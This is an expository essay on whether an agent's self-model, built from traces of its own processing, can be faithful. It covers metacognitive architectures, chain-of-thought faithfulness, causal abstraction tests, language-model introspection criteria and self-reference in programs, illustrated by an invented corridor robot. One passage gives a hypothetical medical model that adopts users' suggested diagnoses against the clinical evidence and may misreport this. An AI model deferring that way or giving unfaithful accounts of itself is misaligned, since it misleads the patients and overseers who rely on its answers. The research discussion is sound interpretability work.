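# Can an agent's model of itself, built from traces of its own thinking, be faithful to its actual computation?

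## What is an introspective trace, and how does an agent build a self-model from it?

An introspective trace is a record of steps in an agent's own processing that the agent can later inspect. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses what to do, such as a person, a robot or a program that plans deliveries. The agent can use this record to build a self-model, which is a representation of its own processing that it uses to explain, predict or change what it does. People do something similar when they think back over a decision and tell a friend why they made it. Since the 1990s researchers have built programs that do it too, and the language models behind today's chatbots write out long passages of reasoning that at least look like traces. In each case, one can ask whether the self-model matches the processing that produced the behaviour.

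### Two levels and a model

Psychologists and computer scientists commonly divide an agent's work into two levels. The object level deals with the world, for example by recognising a face, planning a route or finding a word. The meta level monitors and controls the object level. When a speaker has a word on the tip of the tongue, the object level searches memory, and the meta level detects that the search is getting nowhere, stops it and switches to another strategy, such as describing the thing instead of naming it. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, a review of about three dozen computer architectures that remember their own processing, and they credit the two-level scheme to a 1990 model by Nelson and Narens. The levels are roles, and a single mechanism can fill both. Nearly a fifth of the architectures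 in the review have no separate meta level and apply their ordinary reasoning to themselves.

The meta level works with the self-model. Nolte and colleagues adapt two definitions from earlier work by Sanz and others: a system is cognitive if it uses models of other systems in dealing with them, and metacognitive if it uses models of itself in dealing with itself. Here "itself" means the mind or the program, so a robot's model of its arm's reach belongs to the object level, along with its models of doors and tables. The definition is otherwise broad enough that a diagram of software components or a table of statistics about past behaviour can serve as a self-model.

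A trace has to meet three stricter conditions. The agent must be able to retrieve and inspect the record, so a web server's log that only an engineer reads does not qualify. The record must be ordered in time, which rules out a bare feeling of confidence or a snapshot of the agent's present state. It must also be about the agent's processing, which rules out a list of the places a robot has driven to, because the list contains nothing about how the robot chose them. "Trace" is the most common of many names for such a record. Of 35 architectures, 21 use the word in some form, and elsewhere the same thing has names such as "monitoring buffer" or "operational history".

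A trace of its planning can help an agent revise a plan when circumstances change. For example, a household robot might plan to wash the laundry and hang it outside because the forecast is sunny, but then the forecast changes to rain. If the robot kept a trace, it can find the decisions that relied on the forecast and redo only those. Without the trace, it would have to plan everything again or follow the old plan and hang the laundry out in the rain.

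### Where the idea came from

Marvin Minsky's 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models* gives an early and still useful account of what a model of oneself would be. It says that one object models another for an observer to the extent that the observer can use the first to answer questions they care about concerning the second. This relation involves the model, the object modelled and the observer, and Minsky insisted that leaving out the observer leads to circular definitions. In a self-model, the observer and the object modelled are the same agent. Minsky also noticed that an agent may need a model of its self-model. A man can consult his model of himself to answer how tall he is, but if someone asks what kind of thing he is, he has to describe that model, which requires a model of it.

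A self-model can therefore be good for some questions and bad for others. Minsky returned to this idea in *The Emotion Machine*. Its section *Self-Models and Self-Consciousness* describes a woman called Joan who has several models of herself, covering such things as her goals, competences and social roles. Each works for some questions but may give wrong answers to most others. The models need not be correct or agree with one another, though Minsky thought they would be unlikely to persist if they never helped her. When Joan has no model of how she came to act, she may speak of free will, which Minsky takes to mean "I have no good theory of what made me do that."

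The 1965 paper also contains the germ of the trace. A machine cannot analyse exactly what it is doing at every step while it does it, since it would never get past the first step. But Minsky saw no logical obstacle to a machine with enough memory going over the details of its operation in some state that it had recorded earlier. (He had been revising the paper since about 1954 and did not regard it as finished when he published it.)

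Fifteen years later Jon Doyle, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed a program along these lines. *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) starts from the observation that reasoning is a kind of action. A program that can decide which action to take next can therefore also decide which inference to draw next, provided that it has descriptions of its own beliefs, desires, intentions, inferences and skills. Doyle put all of these into a single language so that the program could reason about them in the same terms. He expected explanation to follow almost as a by-product, because a program that uses its techniques deliberately can explain why it used them. The design required an unusually large overhead in time, space and notation, which he thought any builder of intelligent machines would have to accept. His acknowledgements also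 mention that his programs kept track of where their ideas had come from.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, then asked what a robot would need to know about its own mind to get by in the everyday world. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) answered "quite a lot". His list included "keeping a journal of physical and intellectual events", which the robot could consult for its past beliefs, observations and actions. Nolte and colleagues regard this as the first explicit statement that a robot needs such a journal for introspective consciousness, although a problem-solving system called PRODIGY had kept something that meets their definition by 1991. McCarthy (1995) uses "conscious" narrowly, for information the robot can observe, and he calls what the robot learns by observing it introspective knowledge. Such knowledge could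 let the robot recognise that nothing in its memory will settle a question, so that it has to go and look. In an abstract he last revised in 2002, McCarthy added that programs with much of this ability did not yet exist.

### Who writes the record

McCarthy does not specify who or what keeps the journal, and this matters a great deal. The machinery running the agent can log the trace, the reasoning process itself can write it as a narrative, or the agent can put it together later from memory.

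In a log, separate code writes an entry each time the program applies a rule or calls a planner, and the program's reasoning doesn't affect the wording. Kennedy, who designed one of the architectures in the review to defend itself against tampering, wanted the object level to have no influence at all on the traces of its own activity. That protects the entries from distortion, but the log still misses events that the designer never connected to the logger or that the software discards as unimportant. Some architectures record automatically, while others record only what passes a test of significance.

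In a narrative trace, the agent that does the reasoning also writes the report. The main example is the language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more text. Users found early on that these models often do better on hard problems when prompted to think step by step, and developers then built this into the training. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called its "chain of thought". The model reads its earlier words as it produces later ones, so the text can be part of the process as well as a report on it. However, Nolte and colleagues cite the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who doubts that these texts should be read as traces, because they often do not correspond to valid steps of any algorithm. He would rather treat them as additions to the prompt that happen to help.

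Recollection comes last, after the decision. Minsky (2005), in *Levels of Mental Activities*, gives two cases. Joan sprints across a road in front of a car, remembers only afterwards that she has an injured knee, and goes back over how she made the choice. Carol, a child who has planned how to build an arch out of blocks, tries to explain how she knew what to do: "Perhaps I remembered those other events, and simply did the same things again." Carol is guessing at what must have happened, rather than reading a stored record of her planning, and her guess could be right. Minsky held that all reflection on one's own thoughts rests on "records or traces", which he took to be partial descriptions of earlier mental conditions, and he left open how and when the mind makes them. He also warned that trying to inspect oneself is likely to change what one is inspecting. Such a recollection can become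 a post hoc account, an explanation the agent composes after the decision, which did not guide the decision and may not match its causes.

### From record to repair

Once an agent has a trace, it still has to do something with it. Comparing the architectures in their review, Nolte and colleagues found a typical cycle of five phases:

1. In modelling, the agent translates the data from its monitoring into a model of its own object-level processing.
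2. In diagnosing, it uses that model to look for errors and for performance that falls short.
3. In pinpointing, it searches for the causes of whatever it has found, often by assigning blame to particular steps.
4. In strategizing, it devises ways to overcome those causes and selects one.
5. In repairing, it works out the details of the chosen strategy and directs the object level to carry it out.

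Some architectures merge or skip phases. The cycle is designed to resemble the one many of these systems use to perceive, decide and act in the outside world. Monitoring corresponds to perception and repair to action, so engineers can reuse much of what they have already built for the object level. But this design makes every phase after the first depend on the agent's self-model, which in turn depends on the trace. If the cause of a deficiency left no entry in the trace, the agent may notice the deficiency but be unable to explain it.

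### The corridor robot

In an invented example, a hospital delivery robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward and can take either of two corridors. It gives each corridor 1 point for every metre and 4 points for a wet floor, then takes the one with the lower total. Building work keeps changing the corridors' lengths, which always differ, but never by more than 3 metres. The cleaners never mop both corridors at once.

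The shorter corridor has length *s* and the longer one has length *s* + *d*, where *d* is greater than 0 and at most 3. On a dry day the robot compares *s* with *s* + *d* and takes the shorter corridor. When the shorter corridor is wet, it compares *s* + 4 with *s* + *d* and always takes the longer one, because *d* is less than 4. A wet floor in the longer corridor doesn't change the robot's choice, because that corridor was already longer.

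The robot keeps a trace. Each entry holds the two lengths that went into the choice and the corridor that the robot took. The wet-floor signal is missing. It acts in a reflex layer, a fast and simple part of the control system that adds the 4 to the sum before any software that writes to the log comes into play. People have something comparable in the instinctive reactions that Minsky put at the bottom of his six levels of mental activity, such as turning one's head at a sound. With corridors of 20 and 22 metres, the possible cases are these:

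| Floor | Cost of corridor A (20 m) | Cost of corridor B (22 m) | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dry | 20 | 22 | A 20, B 22, took A |
| A wet | 24 | 22 | A 20, B 22, took B |
| B wet | 20 | 26 | A 20, B 22, took A |

Suppose that for the first two weeks nobody mops the shorter corridor. Every entry in the trace then shows the robot going the short way, so it concludes, "I take the shorter corridor." This is reasonable, because the trace supports no other conclusion.

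Then the cleaners mop corridor A, and the new entry has the same two lengths as the day before but the opposite choice. If the robot runs the five-phase cycle, it will find the exception in the diagnosing phase. In the pinpointing phase it has only the lengths to work with, so the most likely cause appears to be the device that measures them. The robot picks recalibration as its strategy and recalibrates a device that was working correctly. The same thing happens the next time the floor in the shorter corridor is wet.

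When a porter asks the robot which way it goes, it answers truthfully according to the only self-model it has. If the porter relies on that answer and parks a bed across the longer corridor, the robot will get stuck behind it on the first morning that the shorter one is wet. A safety inspector checking whether wet floors affect the robot's choices would do worse, because she would read the self-model and wrongly conclude that they don't.

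Like the porter and the inspector, most people who rely on an agent's account of itself do so because they cannot examine its processing. If they wanted only good performance, the account would hardly matter, as Nolte and colleagues grant for the written reasoning of language models. It matters when they want an explanation, because fluent text can give a misleading impression of human-like thinking. The agent's confidence doesn't help. The corridor robot would have good reason to be confident after two weeks of entries without an exception, but Minsky closed his 1965 paper by observing that the strength of a man's or a machine's convictions about its own mind is evidence only about its model of itself.

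## What would make a self-model faithful rather than merely accurate?

A self-model is accurate if its statements or predictions are true, whatever the reason. It is faithful if it identifies the factors and steps that actually caused the behaviour, at a stated level of detail. Researchers who try to explain neural networks use "faithful" in much the same way. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, describes faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation accurately represents a model's true reasoning process. A self-model can make many correct predictions in a row and still be unfaithful, as in the simple case of the corridor robot.

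### Four standards

We can judge a self-model by whether it predicts the agent's behaviour, identifies the real causes of that behaviour, covers all the causes that matter, and produces reports that depend on the states they describe.

Suppose the shorter corridor is wet on 10 of 100 trips. The robot goes the long way on those 10 trips and the short way on the other 90, so "I take the shorter corridor" is right 90 times. An experimenter then wets the shorter corridor on 50 of 100 trips and keeps the longer one dry. Neither the robot nor its self-model has changed, but the same sentence is right only 50 times. The original 90 per cent depended on how often the cleaners mopped, so the porter could have learned little from it about whether the robot understood its own choices.

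The experimenter's change is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or internal variable to see what depends on it. A self-model that names the right causes should stay accurate after an intervention. "I take the shorter corridor unless it is wet" is right on all 100 trips before the experimenter arrives and on all 100 afterwards. But naming the right causes doesn't guarantee good predictions either. If the robot reported only that "length and wet floors both affect my choice", it would be correct about the causes, but the porter still couldn't work out from the report where to park the bed.

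The original self-model correctly includes length as a cause of the robot's choice, but it leaves out wet floors. Every self-model leaves out nearly everything, including processor timing and battery voltage, so the third standard can only require the causes that matter to the questions people will ask the self-model. How finely the self-model describes a cause also matters. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Explaining a peck by saying that the target was crimson falsely suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one.

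The fourth standard is grounding, which means that a report depends on the state it describes, so changing the state changes the report. Suppose an engineer types the robot's full rule into its memory. The rule adds 1 point per metre and 4 points for a wet floor, and the robot takes the corridor with the lower total. The robot now predicts its own choices perfectly and names every relevant cause. Then a technician lowers the wet-floor penalty from 4 points to 2 and forgets to edit the text. With corridors of 20 and 23 metres and the shorter one wet, the robot compares 22 with 23 and drives through the puddle, but still reports that it would go the long way. Its report was true when the engineer typed it, but never depended on the actual penalty. Grounding alone isn't enough. If the robot read its penalty through a faulty connection that doubled the number, its report would change whenever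 the penalty did, but would always give twice the true value.

### Testing a simple model against a complex computation

One can check the corridor robot's self-model by reading its rule. A neural network may have millions of interacting parts, so any description a person could follow will leave most of them out. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple model counts as a correct description of a complex system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a practical method for neural networks. The method was intended for testing researchers' hypotheses, but it works equally well if the hypothesis comes from the agent.

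The theory treats both the system and the description as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that determines its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its mechanism, usually by holding the variable at a chosen value. The tester then needs an alignment between the two models, which matches each variable in the simple model to a group of variables in the complex one and gives a rule for translating the group's values. The groups cannot overlap, and the alignment ignores any leftover variables.

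If the simple model is a correct abstraction, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the complex system and then translates the result, or translates the intervention first and carries it out on the simple model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

τ(Run(*L* under *i*)) = Run(*H* under ω(*i*)),

where *L* is the complex, low-level system and *H* is the simple, high-level model. The letter *i* stands for an intervention on *L*, ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on *H*, Run gives the values that all the variables end up with, and τ translates the values of *L* into the values of *H*. The equation has to hold for every intervention that the alignment covers, so the two models must agree about what would happen as well as about what does happen.

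In practice, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the system on one input, the base, while setting an internal variable to the value it had on another input, the source. They make the matching swap in the simple model and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree.

The 2021 paper explains this with a network that adds three numbers. We might guess that it adds the first two, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third. To test this, we can run the network on a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6. If the guess is right, replacing the base run's stored sum with the source run's should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

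However, testing only one pair of inputs can give a misleading result. Suppose the network instead adds the last two numbers first, so that the location holds 5 + 6 on the source input. After the swap, it outputs 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, the same result the guess predicts. If the source is 4, 5, 7, the guess still predicts 12, but the network outputs 13. For inputs made of digits from 0 to 9, the guess matches the network's output after a swap for only 6.7 per cent of all possible pairs, even though both give the correct sum for every set of three numbers without a swap.

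The same test works on the corridor robot. In this example, the corridors are 20 and 22 metres long, and three conditions occur in the hospital: both floors dry, the shorter corridor wet, or the longer corridor wet. Each condition can serve as base or source, which makes nine pairs. For each pair, the tester runs the robot on the base but replaces the shorter corridor's total with its total from the source. In each self-model below, the tester swaps the corresponding value: the length in the first, whether the floor is wet in the second, and the total in the third.

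| Self-model | Right on the 3 ordinary inputs | Agrees on the 9 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| "I take the shorter corridor" | 2 | 7 |
| "I take the shorter corridor unless it is wet" | 3 | 8 |
| "I add 4 points for a wet floor and take the lower total" | 3 | 9 |

The second self-model predicts correctly on every ordinary input, so watching the robot in the hospital would never reveal a fault in it. It fails when the base has a wet floor in the longer corridor and the source has one in the shorter. The swap in effect makes both floors wet, which the cleaners never do. The robot then compares 24 with 26 and takes the shorter corridor, but the self-model predicts that it will take the longer one. If a pipe burst and flooded both corridors, a porter who relied on this self-model would look for the robot in the wrong corridor.

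Even the worst self-model in the table agrees with the robot on seven swaps out of nine, because there are only two corridors and most of the swaps don't change which one the robot takes. A high interchange intervention accuracy therefore means little unless one knows which pairs were tested and how well a poor model would score on them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues include the choice of pairs in the definition, as a probability distribution over interventions, and note that the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. In the robot's case that leaves three pairs, on which the second self-model has a perfect score. Because the measure is a proportion, it allows for degrees of faithfulness, but like the robot's 90 per cent, it depends on the mix of cases.

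### Finding the variables in a neural network

The robot stores the total for the shorter corridor in a known place, but a neural network has no labelled places. A researcher has to search its activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes an input) for whatever might correspond to a variable in the simple model.

One older method is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a floor is wet, from a network's activations or input representations. The network may not use the information a probe finds, because a probe only establishes a correlation. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. A swap tests whether changing the activations changes what the network does.

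They then applied the test to two trained networks, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of words such as "every", "no" and "not every". A network based on the language model BERT got 88 per cent of the test cases right, and an older kind of network got 46 per cent. The researchers already had a step-by-step logical procedure that solves the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. The BERT network's activations partly followed this procedure under swaps, but the weaker network's did not. The result supports only a partial match, but it is better evidence of how the BERT network works than its score, since a network could in principle have reached 88 per cent by a quite different route.

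The information may also be spread across many units. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a tiny network that stores two inputs in two internal numbers, but in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. Each number mixes the two inputs, and rotating the axes back recovers them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns such a rotation from examples. The researcher proposes a simple model, and the method looks for the rotation under which swaps in the network match swaps in the model. This made the test far more useful, but it also gave the researcher more freedom to decide what counts as a match.

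### Does the report depend on the state?

The rule the engineer typed into the robot's memory would have passed all these tests until the technician changed the penalty. Causal abstraction compares the content of a self-model with the agent's processing, regardless of where the content came from. Checking the fourth standard requires intervening on the state and seeing whether the agent's self-report (a statement about its own states, dispositions or processing) changes too.

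In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, proposes four criteria for when a language model's self-report shows what he calls introspective awareness. The first is accuracy, meaning that the model's description of its internal state must be true. The second is grounding, meaning that the description must causally depend on the internal state, so that it would change if the state were different. A model may truthfully call itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the type of network behind most current chatbots) because it was trained to say so. This description is accurate but ungrounded, since the model could give it without inspecting its internal state.

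Lindsey's third criterion, internality, requires that the internal state affect the report without going through the model's own output. A model that has started to write strange things may read them back and conclude that someone has manipulated it. The conclusion may be correct, but it depends on the model's internal state only through the words the model has already written, and anyone else reading them could have drawn the same conclusion. Lindsey excludes such cases because they lack the private quality that people usually associate with introspection.

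Lindsey's last criterion is metacognitive representation, which he illustrates with a thought experiment. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating units that push it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and then writes "love" because of the stimulation. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model registered nothing about its own state before writing the word. Lindsey requires the report to come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", that exists before or while the model writes.

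This criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated it directly. He looks for indirect evidence by asking questions that the stimulated word cannot answer by itself. If the experimenter asks whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts, a push towards "love" doesn't produce the word "yes". A model that says yes when someone has tampered with it, and no otherwise, has probably taken the extra step of recognising that something is unusual. (Results from experiments of this kind come later, under "Can a language model report its internal states directly?".)

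In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) considers whether people could ask a model how it works instead of examining it with specialised tools. Li calls a model introspective if there is "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and its mechanisms or behaviour. Self-consistency means that the model's explanations of itself are correct. Li's example is a medical model that tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests, even against the clinical evidence. If the model were self-consistent, its explanation would include the influence of the user's suggestion on its answer.

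Li uses "causal" to mean that the model's reports and its behaviour should each depend on the other. If developers train the medical model to stop deferring to users, it should stop reporting that it defers. If they train it only to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should begin to ignore them. Li concedes that this may be impossible to guarantee for every kind of change, since training could damage whatever mechanism connects the reports to the behaviour.

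The remaining term, privileged access, is an agent's ability to learn things about itself that an equally equipped outside observer could not. By Li's criterion, a model has privileged access if it explains itself better than a second model can explain it. The second model must have equivalent resources for training and for answering, and it must be able to see the first model's inputs and outputs. This rules out a model that merely runs itself a few times and describes what happens, because the second model could run it too.

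Lindsey and Li agree on a good deal, and Li says that self-consistency and causality correspond to Lindsey's accuracy and grounding. But the definitions come apart in several places:

- Lindsey's definition covers descriptions of internal states, whereas Li's also covers descriptions of outward behaviour. A model that correctly reports a habit of deferring to users could satisfy Li's first condition without describing any internal state.
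- Lindsey requires the report to change when the state changes. Li also wants the behaviour to change when the report does.
- Lindsey's internality excludes any report that one could infer from the model's earlier output. Li lets the model write some text before it answers, provided that another model couldn't reconstruct the explanation from that text alone.
- Li leaves out metacognitive representation, because it has no obvious practical benefit for people who want to understand a model.

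The corridor robot has no privileged access. If the porter reads the same log, he will reach the same conclusion about the shorter corridor. If he can also see the floors, which are among the robot's inputs, he will soon know more about its choices than the robot does.

But privileged access and faithfulness are different. An engineer's diagram could give the robot a faithful self-model that anyone else could also have. Conversely, an agent might predict its own choices better than any outsider without being able to say what causes them. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policy introspection, in which a model works out some property of its own outputs, such as the second word it will write, from mechanistic introspection, in which the property depends on the model's internal workings. The paper's benchmark compares each model's predictions about itself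 with other models' predictions about it, and it covers only policy introspection. A model could predict itself better than the other models do and meet only the first of the four standards.

### Several models can pass the same test

Suppose the corridor robot reports that it gives every dry floor a bonus of 4 points, but it actually charges every wet floor a penalty of 4 points. Every total in this self-model is 4 points lower than the robot's. The difference between the two corridors' totals is the same in both, so the self-model always picks the same corridor as the robot. It also agrees with the robot on all nine swaps if the tester is allowed to add 4 to its totals before comparing them. The test therefore cannot distinguish this self-model from one that correctly reports the penalty.

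In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It can also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These are different algorithms, so one would expect a causal test to show which one the network uses.

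The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments, or ways of locating an algorithm in the network, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Each algorithm had at least one, so perfect accuracy didn't single out one explanation. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each. When they trained many such networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect alignment of the smallest kind, and none had exactly one interpretation by the second method. Wider networks generally had more possible explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

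These are toy networks, and the researchers say larger ones might behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. They also found 3,209 working sub-circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

A second result seems more damaging. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the tester may use any reversible mapping between activations and variables, every network matches every algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that it has enough units, and that the possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do. Its two most important assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that in each layer every possible output can be produced by some setting of the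 activations. A sufficiently elaborate mapping can then recover the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network do it. The network passes the test because the mapping has in effect solved the task itself.

The researchers then showed that one can learn such mappings in practice. In their task, a language model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". With a powerful enough mapping, a simple algorithm for the task reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random settings. When the researchers allowed only linear mappings, which include rotations, the score came close to perfect only after full training and roughly tracked how well the model could do the task.

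The usual reply is that the tester must fix the level of detail and the permitted mappings beforehand. Fixing the level of detail removes some apparent conflicts. Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that one process can be an instance of a general learning method, of a specific version of that method, and of that version with particular settings. All three descriptions are correct and compatible. But this cannot answer Méloux and colleagues' objection, because they deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level.

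Fixing the mappings in advance is more effective. If the tester declares beforehand that a "total" in the self-model means the number stored in the robot's memory, the story about a bonus fails, because when the 20-metre corridor is wet, the self-model's total is 20 but the stored number is 24. Geiger, Harding and Icard place this problem in an old debate about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Philosophers found long ago that if any mapping is allowed, almost every physical system counts as computing almost everything. The three propose judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction.

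There is some evidence that requiring a mapping to work on new data can rule out some mappings. When Sutter and colleagues tested a powerful mapping on names that had not appeared in its training, its accuracy was low. But their mappings did generalise to new examples in other experiments, so holding back some of the data isn't a complete safeguard. They offer no general rule for choosing mappings, but they advise researchers to use linear ones if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

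*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear mappings find spurious pathways, which imitate the variable in the hypothesis but link features that have no causal connection. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, the strictest mappings, missed meaningful representations in harder tasks, while looser mappings were more likely to find spurious pathways.

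So the reply refutes the claim that any self-model fits any agent, but it doesn't narrow the candidates to one. The search by Méloux and colleagues already restricted the mappings a good deal, and many rivals remained. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to know. The safety inspector who asks whether wet floors affect the robot's choices will get a correct yes whether the self-model describes a penalty or a bonus. A technician who wants to change the behaviour needs to know where the cause is, and if he believes the story about the bonus, he will search the code for a line that doesn't exist. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a system represents each variable.

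Self-reports in ordinary language are especially prone to this problem because they seldom come with a mapping from their words to parts of the computation. If the robot says "I was being careful", a sympathetic listener can find something in its processing to fit that description after almost any trip. But "I added 4 points because the floor was wet" refers to a particular quantity, so someone can change that quantity and see whether the robot still goes the same way.

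## Could any agent hold a complete model of its own computation?

A complete self-model could mean a complete description of the agent's program, or a complete record of what happened while the program ran. The corridor robot's program is a fixed text that might fill a page, but running it for one busy morning takes millions of small steps, and the record grows for as long as the robot stays on. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that a program can have access to its own full text, but a complete record of its run is much harder to get.

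### A program that contains its own text

A program that prints its own text seems to need a copy of that text inside it. The copy would then need a copy inside it, and so on. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* puts the worry differently: to build such a machine, one would need its description, and so would have to know the machine in advance. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, first as an instruction and then as material for the instruction to work on. It can be done in English:

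> Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces exactly the same line. The line contains a copy of only its first half, from which the reader rebuilds the whole. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, now known as his second recursion theorem. As Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states it, for any program *p* that takes two inputs there is a program *p*\* that takes one, such that for all data *d*

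⟦*p*\*⟧(*d*) = ⟦*p*⟧(*p*\*, *d*),

where the double brackets stand for what a program computes. Whatever *p* does with a text that someone hands to it, *p*\* does with its own text. If *p* prints its first input, *p*\* prints itself. If *p* outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they don't, *p*\* recognises its own text.

The proof needs a specialiser, which takes a two-input program and a value and returns a one-input program with that value built in. Kleene's construction starts with a helper program *h*. Given a text *q* and data *d*, *h* specialises *q* to *q* and passes the result to *p* along with *d*. Specialising *h* to *h* gives a program called *p*\*. Running *p*\* on *d* is the same as running *h* on *h* and *d*, so *h* specialises *h* to *h*, which gives *p*\*, and passes *p*\* to *p* along with *d*. Jones carries out the construction in a tiny language without loops or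 tests, so a program can obtain its own text in a fixed amount of time.

The theorem guarantees that a designer can give a program access to its own text, but not that any particular agent has such access. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply this to language models, arguing that a model able to modify itself completely would need an adequate description of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), though not a literal copy of every one. They find no evidence that current models have complete access to themselves, and call what these models do show "quasi-introspection".

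Even an agent that has the text of its own program may be unable to tell what it will do. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a general method, but an agent may still be able to work out its own behaviour. The corridor robot's rule, for example, is simple enough to work through.

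The text in a quine can also go out of date. Suppose someone changes "Write out" to "Copy out" in the first half of the English example and leaves the quotation alone. A reader who follows the new instruction will still produce the old line. The corridor robot had this problem when a technician changed its wet-floor penalty without editing the rule in its memory. Jones describes a language designed by Amtoft and colleagues that avoids this problem with a special symbol whose value is the text of the running program. An interpreter, a program that carries out other programs, always has that text, so if someone edits the program, the symbol's value changes too.

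### Connecting the description to the process

In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) set out to build a system that could reason about its own reasoning and act on the results. *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) presents 3-Lisp, his programming language for this. He thought such a system needs an account of itself, a causal connection between that account and the process it describes, and a suitable vantage point.

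The causal connection has to run both ways, from the process to the description and back. Smith compares this to a magic kingdom where you could automatically get a recipe from a cake and a cake from a recipe. He also imagines a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. A general description of herself wouldn't help, because she needs to know what she was doing when the canoe went over. Even a good new theory of paddling will help her only if it changes how she paddles. Smith points out that the self-references mathematicians study involve no causation, because mathematical systems don't run.

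3-Lisp achieves the connection through a tower of interpreters. An interpreter runs the user's program, a second interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end. While running a program, an interpreter tracks the environment, which holds the current values of the variables, and the continuation, which represents the remaining work. A program can call a "reflective procedure", which runs one level up, as part of the interpreter, and receives the environment and continuation as ordinary data. One of Smith's examples checks whether a variable has a value, and another discards the continuation, which ends the computation. If the corridor robot's planner ran in 3-Lisp, a reflective procedure could read the wet-floor penalty halfway through the sum, lower it from 4 to 2, and let the sum continue.

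Running one level up also gives a reflective procedure its vantage point, because it has its own environment and continuation, separate from the ones it inspects. Without that separation, programmers usually have to make debuggers "tiptoe" around the debuggers' own working records to avoid interfering with the program being examined.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but 3-Lisp doesn't require one to. Every interpreter above the highest level a program has used does the same routine job, so the system needs to create a level only when a program calls for it. Smith reports that the program that does this is about 50 lines long, but he left a formal proof that it matches the infinite tower for later work.

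Even so, 3-Lisp doesn't give a program a complete model of itself. Smith writes that the designer of a reflective language chooses which parts of the process to make explicit and which to "absorb", meaning that the process relies on them without describing them. 3-Lisp makes the environment and continuation explicit, but it absorbs whatever drives the computation forward, because Smith had no theory of what a process is.

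### A log of every step

Now suppose that an agent tries to record its whole run, with a separate entry for every step, and that writing an entry takes at least one step. The corridor robot reads the length of a corridor and writes an entry for that step. Writing the entry was also a step, so it needs a second entry, which needs a third. Writing *n* entries takes at least *n* steps, and the robot also took the step it set out to record. After *n* entries it has therefore taken at least *n* + 1 steps, so the log is always at least one entry short.

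If each entry takes several steps to write, the log falls further and further behind. Suppose that planning a trip takes 100 steps and logging each step takes 3. Logging the plan takes 300 steps, logging those 300 takes 900, and logging those 900 takes 2,700. *Physical unknowables* cites the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, who admits that his autobiography will lag further behind his life the longer he works on it.

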